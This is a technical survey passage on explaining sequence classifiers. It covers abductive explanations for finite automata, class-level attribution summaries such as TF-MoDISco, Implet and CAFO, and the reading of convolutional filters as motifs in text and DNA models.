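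A finite automaton reads a word one letter at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the word at the end, so it is a sequence classifier with two classes. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) gives the example of an automaton that rejects the word "accc". The only four-letter words it accepts are "abcd", "bcda", "bccc" and words of the form "ab?e", where the question mark stands for any letter from c to z.

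To find an abductive explanation, we start with all four positions fixed and try to free them one at a time:

1. Freeing position 1 allows "bccc", which the automaton accepts, so position 1 stays fixed.
2. Freeing position 2 allows words of the form "a?cc". The automaton rejects all of them, so position 2 can go.
3. Freeing position 3 as well allows "a??c". The automaton still rejects every such word, so position 3 can go too.
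4. Freeing position 4 would allow "abcd", so position 4 stays.

The result is {1, 4}, because any four-letter word that starts with "a" and ends with "c" is rejected. Working from the end of the word gives {1, 2} instead, since no accepted word starts with "ac". These are the only two abductive explanations. The contrastive explanations are {1}, because changing the first letter can give "bccc", and {2, 4}, because changing those two letters can give "abcd". Each abductive set shares a position with each contrastive set, as the duality requires.

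Formal feature attribution scores each feature by the share of these abductive explanations that contain it. Position 1 scores 1, positions 2 and 4 score 0.5, and position 3 scores 0. The score ignores the size of each explanation, although Cuartas Granada and colleagues call it an unbiased measure of influence. In another of their examples, an automaton rejects a 13-step path through a maze. The last step guarantees the rejection by itself, but it scores only 0.125 because it appears in one of eight abductive explanations. Step 11 scores 0.625 even though it can't guarantee the rejection alone.

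The guarantee also depends on what can replace the freed letters. For the rejected word "ceccd", the "e" in position 2 is enough to guarantee rejection if each freed letter must be replaced by exactly one letter, because the automaton accepts no five-letter word with an "e" there. If any non-empty string can replace a freed letter, the result could be "abeeee", which the automaton accepts, so the explanation has to include the "c" after the "e". Allowing these longer replacements may be more useful for a pattern that can occur anywhere in a sequence.

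### What a guarantee costs

Finding one abductive explanation for an automaton is fairly fast, with time growing in proportion to the number of states, the size of the alphabet and the square of the word's length. Finding all of them, which formal feature attribution requires, can take exponentially long because there can be exponentially many. Cuartas Granada and colleagues tested their method on tasks that included 810 DNA sequences with an average length of 1,246 letters. Across all their tests, completed runs took about 20 seconds on average, but roughly 1,000 runs on mazes reached the 10-minute limit. They did not study whether people found the explanations useful.

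Violations of rules about the order of events are harder to explain. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026) presents a method for explaining why a log of events breaks a rule such as "a low battery must be followed immediately by charging". If the battery is low at the last step of the log, that single event guarantees a violation, because no step remains for charging. On six real event logs, the method found every explanation for 1,053 cases and ran out of time on 2,369. The abductive explanations in the completed cases were short, with median lengths of four to six events or non-events.

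Neural networks are harder still, because one can't list the inputs they accept. A separate program called a verifier must prove that no allowed change to the free features alters the class, and showing that a set is minimal takes many such proofs. The guarantee in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) covers only changes up to a chosen size, so a set that withstands small sensor errors may fail if a free reading changes completely. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) handles larger networks by using approximate bounds on the output to discard irrelevant features. Its sets are minimal relative to those bounds but may still contain unnecessary features, and the method also estimates how far they are from truly minimal.

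Learned masks do not require these proofs and work with almost any network that can pass gradients back to its input, including the DNA transformer. They are the only practical choice for many large sequence classifiers, but a mask that preserves the prediction under one kind of replacement may not preserve it under another.

Some methods look for sufficient sets without proving anything about other inputs. In *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets* (Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze, 2020), the features are short phrases that a convolutional text classifier detects. The method switches off the detectors for a phrase and checks whether the predicted class changes. The classifier labelled "Not frightening in the least and very realistic" as negative, and the method found that "not" was necessary for that label. When Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze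 deleted the word, the label changed to positive. This exposed a mistake in how the model handles "not", which they attribute to a training set of only 2,250 sentences.

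## Summarising what the model uses for a whole class

A map, a mask or a minimal feature set explains one decision. Finding out what a classifier relies on for dentists in general requires combining the explanations for many biographies. Simply averaging them can hide much of what the model does, so several methods first sort the sequences, or the highlighted parts of them, into groups.

### Averages with and without signs

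Let φᵢ(x) be the attribution of feature i to the class's logit in sequence x. For a class with n sequences, there are two common averages:

- Mean signed attribution: (1/n) × Σ φᵢ(x)
- Mean absolute attribution: (1/n) × Σ |φᵢ(x)|

Both sums run over the n sequences.

The signed mean shows whether a feature tends to raise or lower the score, but positive and negative attributions cancel. Integrated gradients gave "not" an attribution of −1.5 in "not good". Suppose the classifier treats "bad" as the mirror image of "good", so "not" gets +1.5 in "not bad". If half of the positive reviews contain "not bad" and the other half call something "not good", the signed mean for "not" is 0, the same as for a word that has no effect on the score. The absolute mean is 1.5, but a word that adds 1.5 in every review has the same absolute mean. Reporting both numbers distinguishes all three cases.

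The absolute mean also makes noise look like importance. If an irrelevant word's attributions have random errors of ±0.3, their absolute mean stays at 0.3 however many sequences are included, while their signed mean shrinks towards zero and is typically about 0.03 in magnitude after 100 sequences.

In drXAI, the method for shrinking datasets, Serramazza and colleagues use both averages but pool all the classes. They rank the features by the size of the signed mean and again by the absolute mean, and keep only those near the top of both rankings. This removes features with large attributions that vary in sign. It would also remove "not", which the model uses in every review. When the features are channels, the method averages the signed attributions over time before combining the sequences, so a channel's effects can already cancel within one recording.

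Averaging doesn't remove errors that are always in the same direction. If a method adds 0.2 to the first token's score in every text, the average over a million texts will still include the extra 0.2. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examined whether attribution methods favour certain words or positions, using ten models trained from different random seeds. The preferences differed between methods, which suggests that at least some of the bias comes from the methods rather than the models.

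### What an average profile can hide

A class's average attribution profile can't show whether two patterns are alternatives or occur together. If half of the dentists' biographies mention "teeth", the other half mention "orthodontics", and either word adds 2.0 to the dentist logit, then each word has a mean attribution of 1.0. The averages would be the same if every biography contained both words and each word added 1.0.

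Averaging by position can also hide a pattern that occurs at different places in different sequences. For example, an irregular heartbeat might add 2.0 to the score in whichever of a recording's ten windows it occurs. If it is equally likely to occur in each window, every window averages 0.2 and the map is flat. Averaging absolute values gives the same result. A minor feature that always adds 0.3 in the third window would then produce the only peak on the map, even though the irregular beat adds almost seven times as much to each recording's score.

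Aligning the recordings so that the irregular beats coincide restores the average of 2.0. Clustering solves the problem of alternatives by producing one profile for "teeth" and another for "orthodontics". But if a sequence contains several patterns in varying order, no single shift will align them all, and it is better to cut out the important stretches and compare those.

### Collecting motifs in DNA

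A motif is a short DNA pattern that recurs with some variation, such as the site where a particular protein binds. Biologists usually write it as a position weight matrix, a table with a weight for each of the four letters at each position. *Genomics enters the deep learning era* (Routhier and Mozziconacci, 2022) describes finding such motifs as one of the main reasons to study how a trained genomics network makes its predictions.

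TF-MoDISco builds motifs from attributions. Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)*, describe the steps in detail:

1. **Find important stretches.** The algorithm sums the attributions in a sliding window and keeps the windows that stand out from a background, such as the scores of shuffled DNA. Each of these windows, slightly widened, is a "seqlet".
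2. **Group the seqlets by their effects.** A network may predict the binding of several proteins at once. A seqlet that raises the scores for proteins A and B gets the pattern (1, 1), and one that raises A's score but lowers B's gets (1, −1).
3. **Cluster the seqlets in each group.** The algorithm compares them at different alignments, on both strands of the DNA.
4. **Average each cluster.** It aligns the members before averaging them position by position, so the average describes a pattern that many sequences share.
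5. **Check the result.** It splits clusters that contain two dissimilar patterns and merges clusters that are nearly the same.

Shrikumar and colleagues measure similarity with a continuous version of the Jaccard index, which divides what two sets share by everything they contain:

similarity = Σ sign(xᵢyᵢ) min(|xᵢ|, |yᵢ|) / Σ max(|xᵢ|, |yᵢ|)

Using continuous Jaccard similarity instead of correlation makes the clusters less sensitive to a single extreme attribution. For example, the profile (−1, −1, −2, 4, −1, −1, −1) can be compared with one that keeps only the 4 and is zero elsewhere, and with another that replaces only the 4 with zero. Correlation is higher for the first (0.98 against 0.87), while continuous Jaccard similarity is higher for the second (7/11 against 4/11).

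The second step is useful for comparing classes because it separates shared evidence from evidence for a single output. However, the algorithm discards effect patterns with too few seqlets (fewer than 100 or 1% of the total, whichever is smaller) and moves their members to less specific patterns. A rare motif that supports both A and B may therefore end up among the motifs for A alone. The algorithm later also breaks up motifs with fewer than 30 seqlets. Users can change these thresholds, but with the defaults, a small subgroup of a class can disappear from the summary.

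Checking the motifs is harder than finding them. *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (2024) compares discovered motifs with a database of known human ones and keeps those with support in the literature as the reference. This is a good test of whether the method finds real biology, but a weaker test of faithfulness to the network. If the network relied on an artefact of the laboratory procedure, a faithful summary would include the artefact, which would count as irrelevant in the comparison. A list of motifs also omits how they interact, which Routhier and Mozziconacci call their grammar.

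### Recurring stretches in time series

Meng, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Implet*, apply a similar idea to sensor recordings. They look for stretches with high attributions, which they call implets, and score the stretch from time step l to time step r as

s = Σ |wᵢ| + λ(r − l + 1)

where wᵢ is the normalised attribution of step i and λ is 0.1. A stretch qualifies if it scores at least 1 and is between three steps and half the recording long. The algorithm starts at a step with a high attribution and picks the end point that gives the highest score.

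As printed, this rule can't work as intended. Every extra step adds at least 0.1, so the longest allowed stretch would always score highest. On a dataset of 24-hour pedestrian counts, the rule would usually give stretches of 12 hours, but Meng and colleagues report that stretches typically last three hours. The code presumably differs from the formula.

They then cluster the implets with a version of k-means that uses dynamic time warping, which locally stretches or compresses two series before measuring the distance between them. The distance is calculated from both the readings and their attributions, so two bumps with identical readings can end up in different clusters if their attributions differ. The centre of each cluster is the summary.

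On recordings of people drawing a replica gun or pointing a finger, each class produced two clusters, one for the hand going up and one for it coming down. The two people in the recordings moved quite differently, but both appeared in every cluster. On the pedestrian data, which the model sorts into weekdays and weekends, each class had a single main cluster, in the early morning. Averaging by position would have worked there too, since 3 a.m. is at the same position in every recording.

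Meng and colleagues also replaced the implets with smooth random curves and measured how much accuracy fell on 13 two-class datasets. Removing implets nearly always reduced accuracy more than removing random stretches of equal length. The difference was smaller for InceptionTime, the larger of their two networks, possibly because it could infer the class from the rest of the recording. Results were poor on Earthquakes, where the class depends on several events, and on FordA, where it depends on frequencies that recur throughout the recording. Removing all the implets at once helped on Earthquakes but only partly on FordA.

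Their test of the cluster centres is more informative about class-level summaries. They built the clusters from half of the data, then searched the second half for stretches with a similar shape, without using attributions. Removing these stretches reduced accuracy almost as much as removing implets computed directly from the second half, so the summaries also applied to recordings that were not used to build them.

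### Temporal patterns by class

A summary may show that visits to a quiz page matter without showing whether many or few visits lead the model to predict a pass. *Interactive Visualization for Explaining Value-level Feature Attribution in Event Prediction with RNNs* (Wang, Wang and Ma, 2020) presents ViSFA, a system that also shows the feature values. It explains recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, and measures importance with attention weights.

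The user picks a range of attention, such as the top 10% of events, and ViSFA blanks out everything else. It samples the same number of sequences from each class so that a large class doesn't dominate the display. It does this by dividing each class into many small clusters and drawing one sequence at random from each. It then removes outliers, clusters what remains and plots how a feature's values change over time in each cluster. A cluster of 50 similar students and a single unusual student each contribute one sequence to the sample, so the plots don't show how common each pattern is.

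One case study used 180 days of online activity from more than 1,500 students to predict whether they would pass a course. The raw data showed no clear pattern in visits to the assessment questions for either class. After filtering, a bidirectional network with 88% accuracy showed a clear pattern for failing students, who made no visits between about day 30 and day 80, but hardly any pattern for passing students. The network seems to have classified inactive students as failing and everyone else as passing. With a simpler network, which had 75% accuracy, the pattern for failing students was instead a drop in visits after the second month.

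In the other study, the networks predicted deaths among 14,000 intensive-care patients. Patients who died had received higher doses of non-intravenous antibiotics at the highlighted times. Doctors may give more antibiotics to sicker patients, so this doesn't show that the drugs harmed them. Wang and colleagues caution that the patterns show correlation, not causation.

In most of its experiments, ViSFA found just one cluster per class, and asking for more only split off one or two sequences at a time. ViSFA suggests that the networks learned one dominant pattern per class, but does not claim that this holds generally. Another possible explanation is the clustering method. The paper's algorithm for choosing the sample merges groups according to their two most similar members, a rule called single linkage, which tends to produce one large cluster and a few very small ones. If the final clustering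 uses the same rule, it could easily have merged real subgroups.

The evidence for ViSFA consists mostly of these case studies and one medical expert's comments. The closest thing to a test was retraining the model on the first 180 days of a 285-day course, after the display showed little contribution from later days. Accuracy improved by 4%, which suggests that the attention weights had at least identified the useful period.

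### Ranking channels for each class

Position matters less when the features are channels, because channel 3 is the same sensor in every recording. Kim, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *CAFO*, turn each channel into an image and train a network that multiplies it by an attention value between 0 and 1. They then compute two summaries from these values:

- Global importance of channel j: the mean of its attention over all recordings
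- Class-wise relative importance of channel j for class c: ā(c, j) − (1/(C − 1)) × Σ ā(k, j)

Here ā(c, j) is the mean attention to channel j in recordings of class c, C is the number of classes, and the sum runs over the other classes. An extra term in the training loss penalises similarity between channels' attention profiles across the classes.

To measure global importance, Kim and colleagues removed channels and retrained the network. On recordings from smart insoles with 14 sensors, the three top-ranked sensors gave 94% accuracy, compared with 95% for all 14 and 71% for the three lowest-ranked. The ranking found useful sensors, but retraining tests whether the sensors carry information about the activity, not whether the original network used them.

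Rankings also varied widely between training runs. For one network on the insole data, the average rank correlation between runs was only 0.045 for integrated gradients, compared with 0.352 for CAFO. CAFO was the most consistent method in 11 of 16 comparisons.

They tested the class-wise scores on two datasets where they knew which channels should matter. SquidGame is artificial, with three classes and ten relevant channels for each. WhichFinger comes from a glove with two sensors per finger and has ten classes of movement. A channel counted as important for a class if its relative score was at least zero. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1:

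| Network | SquidGame: CAFO | SquidGame: best other method | WhichFinger: CAFO | WhichFinger: best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNet | 0.983 | 0.811 | 0.679 | 0.635 |
| ResNet | 0.987 | 0.758 | 0.724 | 0.670 |
| MLP-Mixer | 0.949 | 0.994 | 0.709 | 0.861 |
| Vision transformer | 0.925 | 0.883 | 0.531 | 0.811 |

The "other methods" are five standard attribution methods, including integrated gradients and sampled Shapley values. CAFO outperforms them on both datasets with the two convolutional networks, but does clearly worse on the real data with the other two networks. Without the extra loss term, its scores fall to between 0.357 and 0.700, so attention alone identified the relevant channels poorly.

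A channel with a relative score of zero can still help separate the classes. Two classes may depend on the same channel, as with the heartbeats that differ only in the height of one peak. If the network gives that channel an attention of 0.9 in both classes, its relative score is zero even though it determines every classification. This happens because attention measures how much of a channel the network lets through, not which class the channel supports.

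### Subtracting one summary from another

For a single text, subtracting the surgeon attribution from the dentist attribution gives the contrast between the two classes. Subtracting the surgeon summary from the dentist summary doesn't explain what separates the classes, because the two averages use different texts as well as different scores.

In the running example, "clinic" adds 2.0 to both logits, while "teeth" adds 1.0 to dentist and −0.5 to surgeon. Suppose "clinic" appears in 90% of dentists' biographies and 40% of surgeons', and "teeth" appears in 80% of dentists' and 10% of surgeons'.

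| | Dentist summary | Surgeon summary | Difference | Mean contrast over dentists | Mean contrast over surgeons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clinic | 1.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| teeth | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.85 | 1.20 | 0.15 |

The difference between the summaries ranks "clinic" above "teeth", although "clinic" never affects the choice between the two occupations. It scores highly only because dentists mention it more often. In symbols, with P for dentist and Q for surgeon, and with a mean over each class's texts:

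difference of summaries = mean contrast over P's texts + [mean of φᵢ(Q) over P's texts − mean of φᵢ(Q) over Q's texts]

The bracket measures how differently a feature affects Q's score in the two sets of texts. For "clinic" it is 1.80 − 0.80, which accounts for the whole difference.

Subtracting summaries also brings back the ambiguity of single logits. If every logit drops by 3 whenever "clinic" appears, no probability changes. But the summaries for "clinic" become −0.90 and −0.40, so their difference changes from 1.00 to −0.50, while the mean contrast stays at 0.

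This is a case of aggregation bias, in which the mix of cases in a pool changes the pooled comparison. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization* (2026) gives an example from a study of how language models use their layers on different bodies of text. The pooled difference was concentrated in whitespace tokens, and the estimated effect was zero or negative for the other four kinds of token.

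Averaging a contrast avoids the problem, but the choice of texts still matters. The word "teeth" scores 1.20 over dentists' biographies because it often helps the model choose dentist, but 0.15 over surgeons' biographies because it rarely appears there. Both numbers are correct, so a summary should state which set it used. CAFO's relative importance also compares different sets of recordings. Its attention values don't belong to any class's score, so the measure reflects only how attention differs between those sets.

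### Keywords for a whole corpus

Words are easy to pool, but rare and common words need different treatment. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Corpus-level and Concept-based Explanations for Interpretable Document Classification*, wanted something more robust than attention heat maps of single documents, which can highlight punctuation. They score word w for label l as

score(w, l) = total attention to w in documents that the model labels l / (number of times w occurs in the training data + γ)

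Dividing by the word's frequency keeps "the" from scoring highly just because it occurs often. The constant γ, set to 1,000 in one experiment, keeps very rare words from scoring too highly. A word that occurs 200 times and receives 100 units of attention scores 0.083, while a word that occurs five times and receives 4 units scores only 0.004, despite receiving more attention per occurrence.

The keywords exposed two shortcuts. In a news classifier, "boston" and "massachusetts" ranked among the top words for business, because many of the business articles came from *The Boston Globe*. In a classifier of film reviews, the numbers 8, 7 and 9 were strong signs of a positive review, since reviewers often give a rating out of 10. Both shortcuts would be easy to miss in heat maps of a few documents.

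However, the lists don't isolate the words that distinguish one class from another. "Makes" was a top-20 keyword for both positive and negative reviews of beauty products, and "company" was one for both business and technology news. Attention has no sign, so the lists can't show whether such a word supports both classes or counts against one of them.

To test the keywords, Shi and colleagues built a simple classifier that used only these scores and the five words with the most attention in each document. It agreed with the original model on about 85% of test documents. High agreement is expected on the two sentiment tasks, where the model was about 93% accurate. Two unrelated classifiers that were each right 92% of the time would also agree on about 85% of reviews, simply because both are usually right. The disagreements are more useful because they predicted errors. The model was wrong on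 about 5% of documents when it agreed with the simple classifier and on 16% to 22% when it didn't.

They also trained a network with ten attention units, each of which collects a group of related words, so a class can have several subgroups of evidence. For sports, one unit gathered players' roles such as "quarterback" and "striker", and another gathered "coach" and "manager". Three of the ten were meaningless. Without a training step that randomly switched off some units, a single unit carried 82% of the weight, so the number of subgroups depends partly on the training method.

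*NormLime* (Ahern, Noack and colleagues, 2019) combines LIME's local linear models into class-specific summaries. Participants in the paper's user study strongly preferred these summaries to other importance measures, but their preference is evidence that the summaries are plausible, not that they faithfully reflect what the model uses.

### True labels or predicted labels

A summary for "dentist" can cover the people who are dentists or the people the model classifies as dentists. CAFO groups recordings by their true class, while Shi and colleagues group documents by the predicted label because they want to explain the model.

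The choice between grouping sentences by predicted label and by true label determines which errors the summary can reveal. In one of Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze's examples, a classifier labelled a negative sentence as positive, mainly because of the words "any" and "than". Grouping by predicted label puts this sentence in the positive summary, where the two words count as evidence for "positive". Grouping by true label would instead put it in the negative summary, which explains the score for "negative", so the words would appear at best as evidence against that class.

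Even the right grouping can hide an error. Suppose a model correctly labels 900 of 1,000 dentists and mislabels the other 100 as surgeons. It also labels 50 surgeons as dentists because their biographies mention "jaw", which adds 2.0 to the dentist logit and appears in no dentist's biography. Grouped by true label, the dentist summary gives "jaw" a mean of 0. Grouped by predicted label, it covers 950 people and gives "jaw" a mean of 0.11, which few readers would notice. That second summary also excludes the 100 mislabelled dentists, so it can't show what counted against the dentist label in their biographies.

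Grouping by prediction also selects texts with high scores for the class. If "not good" makes the model label some positive reviews negative, the positive summary excludes them. Only the "not bad" reviews remain, so the signed mean for "not" rises from 0 to 1.5 and the word looks like consistent evidence for the class.

Correct predictions, missed members and false alarms therefore need separate summaries. Among the 50 examples wrongly classified as dentists, "jaw" stands out with a mean attribution of 2.0. However, error groups are often too small for some methods to summarise well. With its default settings, TF-MoDISco would break up a motif found only once in each of 20 false alarms, even if it were run on the errors alone.

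## Reading convolutional filters as pattern detectors

All of these summaries combine explanations of individual sequences. For a simple convolutional network, an analyst can instead read much of what the model uses for a class directly from its weights. Each filter scores how closely each short stretch of the sequence matches a pattern, and the output layer gives that pattern a separate weight for every class.

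### From phrases to logits

A one-layer convolutional text classifier works in four steps:

1. It replaces each word with its embedding.
2. Each filter slides along the text and scores every n-gram, a run of n consecutive words. The score is the sum of the products of the filter's weights and the embeddings at that position.
3. Global max-pooling keeps only the filter's highest score in the whole text, or zero if that score is negative. This is the filter's pooled value, p(j).
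4. The output layer computes each class's logit as a weighted sum of the pooled values.

In symbols, leaving out any constant term,

z(c) = Σ W(c, j) × p(j), with the sum running over all filters j

Filter j therefore contributes exactly W(c, j) × p(j) to the logit of class c, and [W(P, j) − W(Q, j)] × p(j) to the difference between the logits of P and Q. Occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values give these same numbers if the features are the pooled values and the baseline is zero.

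Suppose a biography reads "practises oral surgery, teaches oral surgery, fits braces", and the model has two filters for two-word phrases. The first responds to "oral surgery" and the second to "fits braces".

| | Pooled value | Weight for dentist | Weight for surgeon | Contribution to dentist | Contribution to surgeon | Dentist rather than surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
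| Filter 2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| **Sum** | | | | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

Filter 1 detects shared evidence, and filter 2 accounts for the whole gap.

Attributing pooled values to words is less exact. "Oral surgery" appears twice, but max-pooling counts it once. Blanking out either copy leaves the pooled value at 2.0, so occlusion gives each copy an attribution of zero. Blanking out both copies lowers the pooled value to the next-best phrase's score. If that score is 0.5 on filter 1, both logits fall by 1.5 instead of the 2.0 in the table. Average pooling, which class activation maps rely on, would count every copy.

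### Separating informative phrases from accidental ones

Max-pooling selects a phrase for every filter, even when no phrase in the text matches the filter well. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, call the phrases that do match well "deliberate" and the others "accidental", and look for a threshold that separates them. They trained models with 10 or 50 filters, each two to four words long, to classify reviews of films, electronics and businesses as positive or negative.

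They first assign each filter to the class for which it has the highest output weight. Then they run the model on many texts and record the filter's pooled value and whether the model predicted the filter's class. The purity of a threshold t is

purity(t) = texts with p(j) ≥ t that the model assigns to the filter's class / all texts with p(j) ≥ t

If 400 texts reach a value of 3.0 on a positive filter and the model labels 300 of them positive, the purity at 3.0 is 0.75. Jacovi and colleagues use the lowest threshold that reaches a purity of 0.75.

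The thresholds were tested by setting every pooled value below its filter's threshold to zero. On the film reviews, this removed about 44% of the pooled values, and accuracy rose slightly. One filter lost 99.99% of its values, so the filter was evidently unnecessary.

The thresholds make explanations shorter. In a favourable review of a product that "fits perfectly", one of the negative filters had its highest score on "good protection" because the review contained nothing negative. The threshold removes this phrase from the explanation, but the original network still multiplies that pooled value by its weights and adds the result to the logits. The shortened explanation is therefore exact only for the altered network. The accuracy test shows that the two networks perform about equally well overall, but it doesn't show that they agree on each text.

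The value of 0.75 also doesn't suit every model. Jacovi and colleagues note that with more filters, each one is less closely tied to the final decision, so the same purity discards more phrases. Assigning each filter to a single class works well with two classes, where the higher weight shows which class the filter supports, but with more classes it can hide evidence that classes share. A filter with weights of 1.0 for dentist, 0.9 for surgeon and −1.0 for accountant would count as a dentist filter, although it mostly separates the two medical jobs from accountancy.

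### What a single filter detects

A filter's score for a phrase is the sum of one score per word. For one filter in the electronics model, "still working perfect" scores 1.58 + 1.22 + 3.62 = 6.42. The highest-scoring combination of any words is "saves delight invaluable", at 9.0. On average across all the filters, the best phrases in real text scored 30% less than the best possible combinations. Jacovi and colleagues investigated two explanations for this gap.

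First, one filter can detect several kinds of phrase, each depending on different word positions. They clustered the phrases above the threshold by their word scores. For one positive filter in the model of business reviews, 83% of the phrases were in a cluster that included "was super intriguing" and "am so grateful", where the last word usually scored highest. The other 17% included "go wrong when" and "go wrong pairing", where the first two words scored highest. "Go wrong" counts as positive because reviewers mostly write "can't go wrong". A list of only the filter's top few phrases could easily omit the smaller group.

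The second explanation is that some positions rule phrases out. To find these cases, Jacovi and colleagues searched for negative n-grams, their term for low-scoring phrases that differ by one word from high-scoring ones. "Is extremely useful" scores 9.5 on one filter, but "is not useful" scores only 2.86, because "not" contributes −3.4. A negative n-gram often loses to another phrase in max-pooling, so a list of the winning phrases wouldn't show that "not" had cancelled the evidence from "useful". In this filter, "not" only removes support for the positive class, so any direct evidence for the negative class has to come from other filters.

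These findings come from sentiment models with one convolutional layer and a linear output layer. With a non-linear output layer, a filter no longer has one fixed weight per class, and the paper describes finding what it contributes to each class as significantly harder.

### Later text classifiers

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Text Classification Using CNN and Max-pooling*, assign each word a signed contribution to every class. They trace each pooled value to its phrase, multiply it by the class weights, and divide the result among the phrase's words in proportion to each word's share of the filter's score. Subtracting one class's values from another's produces a contrastive map.

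Repeated phrases are a problem for this method too. The printed formula keeps a phrase's score wherever it equals the maximum, so both copies of "oral surgery" would receive the full 2.0, and the attributions for dentist would sum to 5.5 instead of 3.5. Cheng and colleagues support the explanations only with case studies, but their model was competitive with a standard convolutional network. It was more accurate on one set of news articles (97.0% against 95.7%) and less accurate on a set of questions (89.5% against 91.2%).

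*Discovering influential text using convolutional neural networks* (Ayers, Sanford and colleagues, 2024) interprets filters the same way to find phrases that influence people's reactions. It keeps the max-pooling and the linear output layer but penalises filters whose scores are highly correlated, to reduce duplicates. It also replaces fixed word embeddings with embeddings from BERT, a language model that takes the surrounding text into account.

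They first tested a case with a known answer, training the network on 28,386 posts from the Chinese social network Weibo to predict which ones a content-review tool would block because of a blacklist. The network was 87% accurate, and its filters recovered at least five of the blacklisted phrases. A logistic regression on short phrases recovered three, and a topic model's topics did not clearly match any.

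In the second test, the network predicted whether companies had responded promptly to consumers' complaints. Two filters had almost the same output weight, 0.77 and 0.75. Ayers and colleagues then used the pooled values to estimate each filter's effect on the actual outcomes in new complaints. The first filter's effect was 0.01, indistinguishable from zero, and the second's was 0.32. The network predicted this outcome poorly, with an F1 score of 0.33, so a filter's output weight could easily be a poor guide to its effect on the actual outcome.

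Ayers and colleagues also warn that BERT's embeddings contain more information than the visible words, so a filter that seems to detect "oral surgery" may be responding partly to the rest of the biography. Two copies of the phrase can then have different scores, and deleting one can change the other's score.

### Filters as motifs in DNA

DNA models usually encode each position as four numbers, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the others. A filter then has the same layout as a position weight matrix. To turn a filter into a motif, researchers scan many sequences with it, collect the stretches that score above a threshold, and count how often each letter occurs at each position. They then compare the result with known motifs in a database such as JASPAR. According to *Deep Learning and Explainable AI* (2025), an early network called Basset recovered many known protein-binding motifs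 from its 300 filters this way.

Researchers choose the cut-off. In 2026, *Large-scale data-driven pre-trained DNA models enhance performance across diverse genomics tasks* used 80% of a filter's maximum score, while *DeepGeSeq* used 90%. A higher cut-off keeps only the closest matches, so the motif can look less variable than the sequences that activate the filter.

But filters often don't correspond to whole motifs. Koo and Eddy (2019) investigated why in *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks*. They generated 25,000 random 200-letter DNA sequences, planted one to five motifs in each, and trained networks to detect which of 12 proteins' motifs were present. The networks had two convolutional layers, with 30 filters in the first, and differed in how many neighbouring positions the first max-pooling step merged into one.

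| Positions merged | Classification score (AUROC) | Filters matching any motif in JASPAR | Filters matching a planted motif |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no pooling) | 0.972 | 24% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 0.955 | 45% | 13% |
| 25 | 0.973 | 99% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.958 | 89% | 88% |

The first and third networks classified equally well, but only the third had readable filters. With little or no pooling, the second layer receives precise positions, so it can assemble the motif CACGTG from one filter that detects CAC and another that detects GTG. Once the network classifies correctly, training no longer pushes the first layer to learn the whole motif. Pooling over 25 positions blurs the locations of the two halves, so the network must detect whole motifs in the first layer to classify well. In the network without pooling, 85% of the second-layer filters matched planted motifs, which supports this explanation.

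The table also shows that a database match is weak evidence. Without pooling, 24% of the filters matched a known motif, but almost none of these motifs were in the data. Half of the 320 first-layer filters in TransBind, a 2026 model described in *Integrating protein and DNA embeddings for improving genome-wide transcription factor binding site*, matched known motifs, and 36 of them matched the motif of a single protein, CTCF. This doesn't necessarily mean that CTCF is especially important to the model. Koo and Eddy found that the number of filters per motif varied even when all motifs were equally common, probably because some motifs are easier to learn than others.

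On real DNA, networks with more readable filters performed slightly worse. The share of first-layer filters that matched a relevant motif rose from 2% without pooling to 75% with pooling over 25 positions, while the AUROC fell from 0.918 to 0.903.

### Building motifs into the network

Restricting the network can guarantee readable filters, which ordinary training may not produce. *Multinomial Convolutions for Joint Modeling of Regulatory Motifs and Sequence Activity Readouts* constrains each filter to be a motif, so it needs no conversion. *ExplaiNN* (Novakovsky, Fornes and colleagues, 2023) gives each filter its own small network and adds up the outputs of these units with one weight per class. A unit's contribution to a class is its output times its weight for that class, so within-class and contrastive readings are exact as far back as the units.

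The researchers trained ExplaiNN to predict where 50 proteins bind. These proteins have 33 distinct types of binding motif, of which the model recovered 19 with 100 units and 21 with 300. DanQ, a more complex network, recovered 19 or 20 depending on how the researchers extracted the motifs. The units' weights could be misleading when read without their outputs. Several units with CTCF-like motifs had negative weights for CTCF, which suggests that the motif makes predicted CTCF binding less likely, but these units contributed negligibly to the prediction.

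ExplaiNN can't capture interactions between different motifs, because each unit contains only one filter. On fruit-fly DNA where such interactions matter, its predictions had a correlation of 0.61 with measured activity for one type of regulatory sequence and 0.71 for another. A conventional deep network reached 0.68 and 0.74.

Convolutional motif kernel networks also build in the position of a motif, which global max-pooling discards. Ditz, Reuter and Pfeifer (2023), in *Inherently interpretable position-aware convolutional motif kernel networks for biological sequencing data*, replace the filters with anchor points. Each anchor point is a learned pair of a motif ω and a position p. The network compares it with the stretch ω′ at position q of the input:

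similarity = exp(α(ω · ω′ − k)) × exp((β / 2σ²)(cos(π(p − q) / L) − 1))

Here k is the motif's length and L is the length of the sequence. The first factor is 1 for a perfect match and falls with every mismatch, at a rate set by α. The second is 1 when the positions are equal and falls with the distance between them, more slowly when σ is larger. β adjusts for the scale of the positions.

The synthetic test used L = 100, k = 5, α = 1, β = 1,000 and σ = 4. With these values, a perfect match five positions away has a similarity of 0.68, and one 20 positions away has a similarity of 0.003. If the anchor's motif has one definite letter at each position, a match at the same position with one wrong letter has a similarity of 0.37.

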